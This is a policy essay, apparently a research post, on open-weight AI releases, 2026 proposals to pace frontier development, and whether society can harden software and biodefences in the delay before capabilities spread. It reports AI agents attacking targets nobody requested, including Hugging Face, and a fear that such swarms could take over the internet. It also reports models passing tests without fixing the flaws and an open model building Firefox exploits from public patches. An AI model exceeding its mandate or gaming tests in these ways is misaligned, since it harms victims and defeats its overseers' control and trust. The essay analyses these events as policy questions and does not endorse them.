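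A frontier-tracking regime always has models to protect because its threshold rises with the frontier. For the same reason, it eventually lets everyone have each fixed level of capability. The delay is still useful. A regulator would have a manageable number of models to watch, perhaps 14 to 16 new ones a year on Kumar and Manning's forecast. If a model turned out to be dangerous, its developer could restrict it while governments worked out how to respond. The Diffusion Rule's drafters hoped to learn about the risks of each generation and develop protections before its weights spread around the world.

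For example, selected defenders had Claude Mythos Preview for almost five months before an open-weight model could build complete exploits. This kind of warning depends on the leading developers testing carefully and telling the government what they find, and it can miss small specialised models.

Defenders can also benefit from better models than attackers have. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra models broke into a test network that Kimi K3.1 Pro had failed to breach, so a company using them could find a weakness before someone with the best open-weight model did. But this helps only organisations that can get the closed model, use it to test their own systems and fix what it finds.

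### Power in few hands

The better such a regime works, the more power it gives to a few companies and the governments that license them, which is the drawback Toner warned of. A company that is years ahead in AI could outcompete firms in most other industries. Its government could gain a similar advantage over foreign armies and its own citizens.

The Diffusion Rule showed how divisive it is to choose who gets favoured access. Poland and Portugal belong to the EU and NATO, but neither was among the 18 favoured places, so buyers there would have faced national quotas for advanced chips unless they qualified for an exception. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and from America's partners and allies.

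Supporters can answer, as the drafters did, that people outside the circle lose little because they can still use the best models as a service. But that access lasts only as long as the provider and its government allow it. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, a hospital that relied on either model would have had to replace it that day.

Another reply is that somebody will lead regardless, and it should be a democracy. Sullivan argued similarly that competitors might use American technology against the United States or against their own people. That is a reason to care which country leads, but it doesn't show that the leader should keep the technology among two or three domestic companies, or who would restrain those companies if they misused it.

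Today's short delay makes this objection less pressing. If anyone can have something close to the best model four months later, others can soon do most of what the leaders can do. The objection would be more serious if the lead were several years. Advocates of the design therefore face a tradeoff, because a lead big enough to give strong protection is also big enough to be dangerous if those who hold it misuse it.

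### Racing and catching up

Trying to keep a lead also gives both leaders and followers a reason to hurry. Each time a follower closes part of the gap, the leaders can restore it only by advancing or by holding the follower back. A government that wants "as large of a lead as possible" never has a big enough lead. Its rival sees a growing threat and spends more on its own chips and models. The rival may also encourage its companies to publish weights, which weakens the leaders' business and wins customers abroad. Under the Diffusion Rule, a strong open release would have removed licence requirements from the leaders' older models, so American companies would have had one reason to welcome it.

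The race itself is dangerous if it leads developers to skip tests or train systems they can't control. People who want few developers at the frontier because they fear losing control of AI should therefore worry about a policy that keeps those few racing. Two leaders might coordinate more easily than ten, but only if their governments want them to, and export controls aimed at one of them make coordination harder.

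Finally, the followers may catch up. The design assumes a gap between the best closed model and the best open one. If that gap had closed, the Diffusion Rule's exemption would have covered almost every closed model, leaving the government almost nothing to license. A government could respond by restricting open releases at the frontier, but it would then need to control what every capable developer in every country publishes, which is the task that makes a fixed regime hard to enforce.

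## What happens to each design if the leading developers slow down?

If the leading developers slow down and nobody else does, open-weight models catch up with them. A frontier-tracking threshold then protects a shrinking lead, and the slowdown does little to help a fixed threshold unless the followers slow down too. This became a practical question in 2026, when the heads of the leading American AI companies said publicly that they wanted to slow down.

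### The proposals of 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The statement doesn't commit the signatories or their employers to anything, and it doesn't mention open weights. The think tank IFP later reported over 1,300 signatories.

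Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

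He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Frontier companies in democracies would also agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps don't include a rule about publishing weights.

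Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. If only one slows down, the other sets the frontier, and the lead over open-weight models stays much the same.

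In November, Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. The commitment would bind only developers that joined, so another developer could train a model past the limit and publish its weights.

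On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation for frontier companies that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on self-improvement. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day wait and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

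Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. For open weights, it matters a great deal whether the leading developers stop or only slow down, and how much they slow down.

### When the lead runs out

Progress can be counted in months at the leaders' old speed. At first, the leaders are L months ahead of the best open-weight model. They then slow to a fraction s of their old speed, while the followers carry on as before. The followers gain 1 − s months on them every month, so after t months:

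gap = L − (1 − s) × t

The gap closes when:

t = L / (1 − s)

| Leaders' speed | Gap closes if L is 4 months | Gap closes if L is 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt (s = 0) | 4 months | 6 months |
| Half speed (s = 0.5) | 8 months | 12 months |
| 80% of old speed (s = 0.8) | 20 months | 30 months |
| 90% of old speed (s = 0.9) | 40 months | 60 months |

After t months, the leaders are (1 − s) × t months behind their old schedule, so they have gained that much extra time and lost the same amount of their lead.

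Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. That is longer than the American lead in general ability, which is about four months. He also writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the lead, but a slowdown that long can preserve it only if the followers slow down as well.

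Slowing only the leaders also doesn't delay public access to a dangerous capability. Suppose the leaders would have reached capability Y in six months, and open-weight developers six months later. If the leaders slow to half speed and the followers keep their pace, both reach Y in month 12. The leaders' time to Y, T(Y), rises from 6 months to 12, and the followers' lag, L(Y), falls from 6 months to 0, so Y still becomes open in month 12. The slowdown only removes the six months in which Y would have existed solely behind closed developers' safeguards.

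The measures Anthropic has adopted are too mild to have much effect of this kind. Even if every leader copied the six-week postponement for its next model, a four-month lead would shrink only to about 2.6 months. If a new generation of models takes four months and the waiting period adds its full length each time, a 14-day wait would slow the leaders to about 90% of their current speed, and a four-month lead would last more than three years. A 90-day wait would slow them to 57%, and the lead would last about nine months. Both figures exaggerate the slowdown, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

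*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a stricter rule, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. That is longer than the present delay. American researchers would have to work with nine-month-old models, while a Chinese laboratory not bound by the rule could download a model equal to the frontier of four months ago.

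Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of its computing a company may spend on making AI more capable. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute this way. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself ever faster. If followers four months behind did not slow down, they would reach that point eight months before the leaders. Larsen and Dean think the year would probably not be enough, and would use it to set up a more durable regime.

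### Followers who need the leaders

The analysis so far ignores that the followers' speed depends partly on the leaders. Followers distil the leaders' models, rebuild their methods and sometimes steal their secrets. Lifland and colleagues expect a slowdown by the United States alone to slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. *America First* also questions whether China would overtake a United States that slowed down alone, on the grounds that only one country can produce a frontier model.

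The formula can allow for this. Suppose a share d of the followers' progress comes from the leaders and slows in proportion. The followers' speed is then 1 − d(1 − s), and the gap closes after:

t = L / ((1 − s) × (1 − d))

With L = 6, s = 0.5 and d = 0.5, the gap closes in 24 months instead of 12. If d is 1, the gap never closes. The leaders then reach Y in month 12 and the public gets it in month 24, a year later than without the slowdown. So a slowdown by the leaders can delay the spread of a dangerous capability to the extent that followers are copying them.

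Nobody has measured d, and it probably changes as the gap narrows. When the leaders slow down, followers still have months of published ideas and released models to learn from, so they may keep close to full speed for a while. Copying helps them less as they approach the leaders' level, and it does little to take them beyond it. This suggests the lead would shrink quickly at first and more slowly later, and followers might draw level without overtaking. But followers don't rely only on copying. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 directly on hacking tasks, and a developer could continue such training without new American models.

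A slowdown in training models is also different from a slowdown in research. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that under a limit like Pachocki's, companies would keep accumulating better algorithms without using them to train stronger models. If China stole those algorithms, he writes, the slowdown would probably end suddenly. Otherwise, the leaders could jump ahead again as soon as they lifted the limit. Their apparent lead would disappear during the slowdown, but they would still have a hidden lead in algorithms, which makes security against theft even more important than before the slowdown.

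### From a halt to a fixed threshold

A frontier-tracking regime can survive a short or mild slowdown, though the leaders' advantage over open-weight developers shrinks. It can't survive a lasting halt by the leaders alone, because once open-weight developers reach the level where the leaders stopped, everyone has the most advanced AI. The next developer to advance may then be one that publishes its weights.

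For a halt by the leading developers to last, governments would have to stop the followers at the same level. The halt would then become a fixed threshold for every developer in every country, which would require chip inspections and a ban on publishing weights. People who ask the leading companies to stop for good are therefore also asking for these controls, whether or not they say so. Amodei avoids this problem by rejecting a halt, but a long enough slowdown would eventually require the same controls.

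The capability level at which the leaders stopped would also matter. A halt in December 2026 would come too late to contain hacking ability on par with Claude Mythos 5, because anyone can now download a model with that ability. It could still help to contain an ability that no model has yet. If the leaders never build a model with that ability, nobody can distil or steal one from them, and each follower has to develop the ability alone. Restraint by the leaders would therefore usefully supplement a fixed regime, but it would not adequately replace one.

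### Is the lead worth spending?

The leaders might reasonably give up some of their lead. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He now calls current models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Someone who mainly fears losing control of the most advanced systems could sensibly trade three months of lead for three months of safety work. But the followers would reach the frontier without having done that work, so the leaders would have to publish what they learned. The trade makes less sense for someone who fears terrorists and criminals, because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model no matter how well its developer understood it.

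Tighter chip controls could slow the followers as well. Amodei wants the United States to maintain its export controls, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei backs three bills, called MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The catch-up formula indicates roughly how tight the controls would need to be. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, making up for a one-year slowdown means leaving followers with a sixth of the compute they would otherwise have, and making up for a two-year slowdown means leaving them with a thirty-sixth. So far, controls have not visibly lengthened the followers' delay.

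Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US lead over China should be judged by compute rather than months. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which lets it run more experiments and put more AI systems to work in its economy and, if needed, its army. As AI takes over more research, that compute increasingly does the work of extra researchers. Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute or export controls failed, but concludes that the lead time lost by slowing down looks tolerable. The argument is a good answer to fears about China but not to fears about open weights, because a criminal needs only one copy of a model.

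### A limit that includes China

American officials have mostly treated Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down. On September 8, according to the Center for American Progress, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A week later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

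The Center for American Progress wants the administration to bring up pacing with China anyway. IFP recommends using the two governments' AI dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. Amodei credits the White House with steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

The effect of a shared limit depends on whether it restricts speed or capability. If leaders and followers both dropped to half speed, a six-month delay would grow to 12 months, because followers would take twice as long to cover the same distance. A frontier-tracking regime would benefit, and each new danger would reach the public later. But China would stay behind, and *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that it will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib thinks the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get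 a mutual deal.

A common ceiling on capability would be easier for China to accept, since Chinese companies could catch up until both countries reached the ceiling. For the same reason, American officials who want to stay ahead would like it less. Unless the agreement also covered publication, open-weight developers could release any model up to the ceiling.

Suspicion in China will make either kind of deal harder. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese experts who believe both American camps aim to contain China and preserve American dominance. They have some grounds for this, since Amodei wants to combine coordination with export controls.

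### Who would set the pace?

Critics at home suspect the companies of protecting themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was about to sell shares to the public.

In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but expects any such regulation to end in capture by the companies it covers. He argues that only the leading laboratories understand the technology well enough to help write the rules, and only big companies can afford the lawyers to follow them. He also expects each incident to add a rule that nobody ever removes.

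The charge of entrenchment is weaker against a limit that binds only the leaders, because they would lose their lead. It is stronger against measures that hold followers back, such as chip controls, action against distillation, or testing rules that a small company can't afford. Those measures would also let the leaders slow down without losing their position. Anthropic's commercial interest and its safety argument therefore both favor them, which is a good reason to let someone else make the decision.

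Gold would instead require companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public on the day of its release, but would exempt internal models. He says this would really slow the leaders down, presumably because competitors could sell the same model, leaving its developer with less money for the next one. The rule would prevent entrenchment, but it would also cut the delay to zero for every publicly offered model and give companies a strong reason to keep their best models to themselves.

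## Can society prepare in the time the delay buys?

A software company with a good security team can prepare for a new hacking ability in a few months. Volunteer programmers, hospitals and power companies mostly can't prepare that quickly, and the main defences against a biological attack take years to put in place. Whether the delay is long enough depends on who has to prepare and how early they start.

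### When the clock starts

The adaptation buffer that Toner wants governments to use starts when people can clearly foresee that AI will soon have a dangerous ability, and ends when the ability is widely available. A good forecast can come before any model has the ability, so the buffer can be longer than the delay between closed and open-weight models. If F(X) is the date of the forecast, T(X) the date of the first closed model with X and L(X) the delay, then:

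buffer = T(X) + L(X) − F(X)

Defences arrive in time only if the buffer is longer than D(X), the time it takes to build them and put them into use.

Toner would lengthen the buffer by forecasting earlier, so that it starts sooner, and by modestly delaying open releases, so that it ends later. The need for earlier forecasts is one reason she welcomes trials that measure how much models help people with dangerous tasks. Z.ai briefly delayed an open release in August 2026, when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Axios reports that only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime, in controlled environments. Two weeks is enough time for a company to install an update it already has, but not to find and repair hundreds of flaws.

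In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. That February, OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving such help. Around the end of the year, open-weight models probably reached the level at which companies had tightened their safeguards. Counted from February, the buffer therefore lasted about ten months, three months longer than the delay counted from Claude Opus 4. If the dangerous level is higher, as the laboratory trial with 153 novices suggests, the buffer may not have ended.

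She doesn't promise that the strategy will work. A new technique could suddenly make already published models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Rapid progress could also bring several threats at once. If a new dangerous ability appears every six months and each takes 18 months to prepare for, governments and companies have to prepare for three at the same time.

### Avoiding, withstanding and recovering

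*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences by where they interrupt the sequence of events that leads to harm. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Nonproliferation works on the first two steps, while adaptation takes those as given and works on the rest.

If the threat is an attack on a power grid, avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for example through agreements between countries to bring attackers to justice. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, for example when AI tools guard networks and utilities share warnings. Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack through backup equipment, compensation and plans for quick repairs.

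The expected harm is roughly a product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

If each kind of measure halves one of these numbers, the expected harm falls to an eighth. Half-finished preparations are therefore worth having, and a buffer shorter than D(X) still helps, though it helps less when a single success would be a catastrophe.

Bernardi and colleagues, like Toner, expect a fixed limit to reach ever smaller developers. Restrictions relative to the best systems may remain more feasible, but they would have to come with adaptation, so a government that chooses a frontier-tracking threshold has to prepare for every ability that falls behind the frontier.

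### What early access achieved

Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt so far to use a buffer deliberately. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the programme later added about 150 more, in over 15 countries.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of patches. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old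 bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which companies everywhere build into their products and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself. The figures for May come from Anthropic's update and the Cloud Security Alliance, and those for November from the public dashboard of Anthropic (2026):

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
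|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws in a little over five months, or about 100 a month. At that rate, clearing the 4,458 outstanding reports would take almost four years. The true position is probably better, because many of the reports are recent, Anthropic doesn't detect every patch, and some reports describe bugs that are trivial or not real. Even so, the backlog tripled while the buffer was running out.

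Human labor limits how quickly flaws get fixed, because somebody has to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is, write a report and design a repair that doesn't break anything else. In May, a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announces free scans by the company's strongest models, which will add to the findings. Anthropic also sends unchecked reports to some projects at their request, and by November these made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports.

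Developers have to spend time checking a scanner's reports, including those that turn out not to describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner about curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's developers decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine.

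VulnCheck calls the effort a staggering failure and counts only 217 fixes, compared with Anthropic's 629. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, VulnCheck's figure covers findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to the report. Neither figure includes vulnerabilities that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so both have a commercial interest in how the effort is judged.

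The partners' own repairs may be the most valuable part of Glasswing, but outsiders can barely check them. The security expert Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic refuses to release details and asks people to trust it. In October the company merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still see repair as the real bottleneck.

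While a flaw waits to be repaired, attackers may find it too. VulnCheck found that the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in November, and suggests that other people are finding the same flaws while the reports wait. If other defenders can find them, attackers with similar tools probably can too. But so far VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws might have been of little use to attackers, or the repairs might have come in time.

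AI can also help repair flaws, but less reliably than it finds them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious, complicated flaws under varying instructions. The models seldom produced a complete repair without changing how the program behaved. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. The researchers chose hard cases, and companies working on their own code have had more success. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were able to work quickly partly because they didn't need an outside volunteer to accept each repair.

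### From a repair to a protected computer

A patch protects a computer only once it is installed. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, collected data on how long this takes for several kinds of software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* adds a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment.

| Who needs the repair | How long it takes |
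|---|---|
| Firefox users | A median of 19 days from public fix to release, for 18 fixes from early 2026 |
| Windows computers under Microsoft's managed updates | Typically 7 days for the update to reach 90% of them, and 11 days until a forced restart |
| Large organisations in general | Many weeks or months |
| Operators of industrial equipment | Only 15% install patches monthly or more often |

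Industrial operators have reasons to be slow to install patches. Nearly half of those surveyed blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and nearly half worried about stopping their equipment. A water company can't restart its pumps whenever a supplier publishes an update, and some of its machines may be too old to still get patches. Glasswing also seems to have left out the big makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric.

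Slow updating used to be less dangerous because attackers were slow too. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which exploited a flaw in Windows, came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. According to figures cited by IAPS, the average time between a flaw's disclosure and an exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested how much an open-weight model adds to this danger. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix before it reaches users. The researchers set up GLM-5.3 the way an unsophisticated attacker might and gave it only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just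 by visiting a malicious web page.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took 12 to 48 hours. None of the companies providing the model refused the requests. The $1,000 excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including the cost of a realistic test environment. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27.

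Mozilla had already cut the time between releases. Firefox and Chrome now both update every week, which may still be too slow. Suppose a repair becomes public at a random moment in the week and ships in the next weekly release. An attacker who needs two days to build a working exploit will finish before the release for five repairs out of seven. One who needs 12 hours will finish in time for 13 out of 14. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, but this doesn't hide the changed code.

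Glasswing produces thousands of repairs, and each one made public also gives attackers a clue about the flaw it fixes. Users who update quickly are much safer, but those who take months may be worse off for a while than if nobody had found the flaw.

Soon after the launch of Mythos Preview, IAPS expected that Chinese models could match it by November 2026 or earlier, which is roughly what happened. Mozilla used the intervening months well, but they were far too short for securing industrial equipment. Chmura notes that Anthropic itself said securing critical infrastructure might take years.

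### Does a stronger model cancel a weaker one?

Defenders with newer models can most plausibly beat attackers with older ones in software. A company can run the best closed model on its own code before publishing it, and one repair can protect every user. An attacker with an older open-weight model then has to search for flaws that a stronger model missed. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders finally have a chance to win "decisively", after years in which neither the software industry nor attackers had won.

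This would require serious flaws to run out, or at least become very rare. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that a stronger model had found another 81 flaws in Firefox. Mythos Preview had found 271 in the version Mozilla was preparing in the spring. The smaller number could mean that fewer flaws remain, but the two searches may have differed in effort and scope, and Mozilla had added new code in between.

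The Epoch AI study is a fairly direct test of the idea that a better model cancels a worse one, and the idea did badly. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview, which scores higher than GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's own hacking index. GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox anyway, because the published repairs pointed to the flaws. A stronger model can find a flaw first, but that helps users only if the repair reaches them first as well. (Ament and colleagues don't draw any conclusion about the overall balance between attack and defence.)

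Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, The Next Web reports. Z.ai also argues, according to Baptista and Chen, that small security teams and open-source developers should have their own advanced tools instead of depending on a few closed providers. It plans to audit selected open-source projects under the name "Open Source Shield". Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise the release of GLM-5.3, accept that defenders can benefit from it.

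This is an advantage for an organisation outside Glasswing, because it doesn't have to send private code to anyone or wait for a company's approval. Safeguards on closed models can also get in the way of legitimate security work, which is why Anthropic lets verified professionals work without some of them. But Hugging Face is an AI company with skilled engineers, so its success gives little reason to think that a rural hospital could do the same.

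Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an April 2026 AI newsletter article, argued that the cost of running such a model would hold back most attackers. Its rough guess was that a model the size of Mythos Preview would need about 100 H100 chips, at $10,000 a day. It also called a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models a blessing. Both estimates now look too optimistic for hacking. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits less than five months after Mythos Preview, and an attacker can rent it for far less than $10,000 a day.

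Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the case for openness. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Numbers also favor an attacker who doesn't care which hospital it hits, because one vulnerable hospital is enough. Suppose 500 hospitals use the same software and each has a 99% chance of installing a repair in time. The chance that at least one remains open to attack is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%.

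However, on average only five hospitals remain exposed in this example, instead of 500. The work of the other 495 greatly reduced the harm, and the remaining five can recover if they have backups. Defenders against hacking can fail to stop many attacks and still keep the total damage tolerable, provided the victims don't include something like a national power grid.

### Why biology is harder

With a contagious virus, the one victim in 500 can infect the others. Attackers also have the advantage of speed, as Amodei argued using the example of the Covid vaccines.

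Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. American regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines in December. Trials and manufacturing took most of those eleven months, and vaccinating the public took longer still. A stronger AI model might design a vaccine in an hour, but people would still have to test it, make billions of doses and inject them. A better model therefore offers less protection against a worse one in biology than in hacking, where a company can send the same fix to every computer in a week.

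Amodei's comparison is most convincing if the defence starts when the attack does. Most of the measures Toner lists are things governments can do beforehand, though she stresses that she is no expert in biosecurity. Governments could have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA to make it harder for an attacker to get the materials. They could stockpile protective equipment and watch for unusual outbreaks. They could also fund drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine, and factories that can quickly switch to a new product.

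Screening and masks don't depend on knowing which virus an attacker will choose, so they answer part of Amodei's argument. Screening is what Bernardi and colleagues call an avoidance measure. It has to cover nearly every supplier to work well, since an attacker can look for one that doesn't check its customers. Masks help society withstand an outbreak, but only if people have them when it begins. Vaccines mostly help society recover from one.

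American policy did not move steadily in this direction in 2025. President Biden's 2023 AI order had led to a rule that federally funded researchers should buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise or replace the rule within 90 days. In August, the US health department began to wind down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna had designed so quickly.

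Suppose a full set of biological defences takes five years to build. For the defences to be ready if open-weight models reached the dangerous level at the end of 2025, work would have had to start at the end of 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Delaying open releases by one or two years would provide only part of the five years, and the rest would have to come from starting before the evidence was clear. A government doesn't need to believe any particular forecast about AI to start early, because the same defences help against natural pandemics.

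Defenders have one advantage in biology, which is that physical obstacles to an attack remain after a model's weights are public. In hacking, the buffer more or less ends at that point. Anything that keeps the physical obstacles in place lengthens the buffer in biology, and DNA screening is probably the cheapest way to do so.
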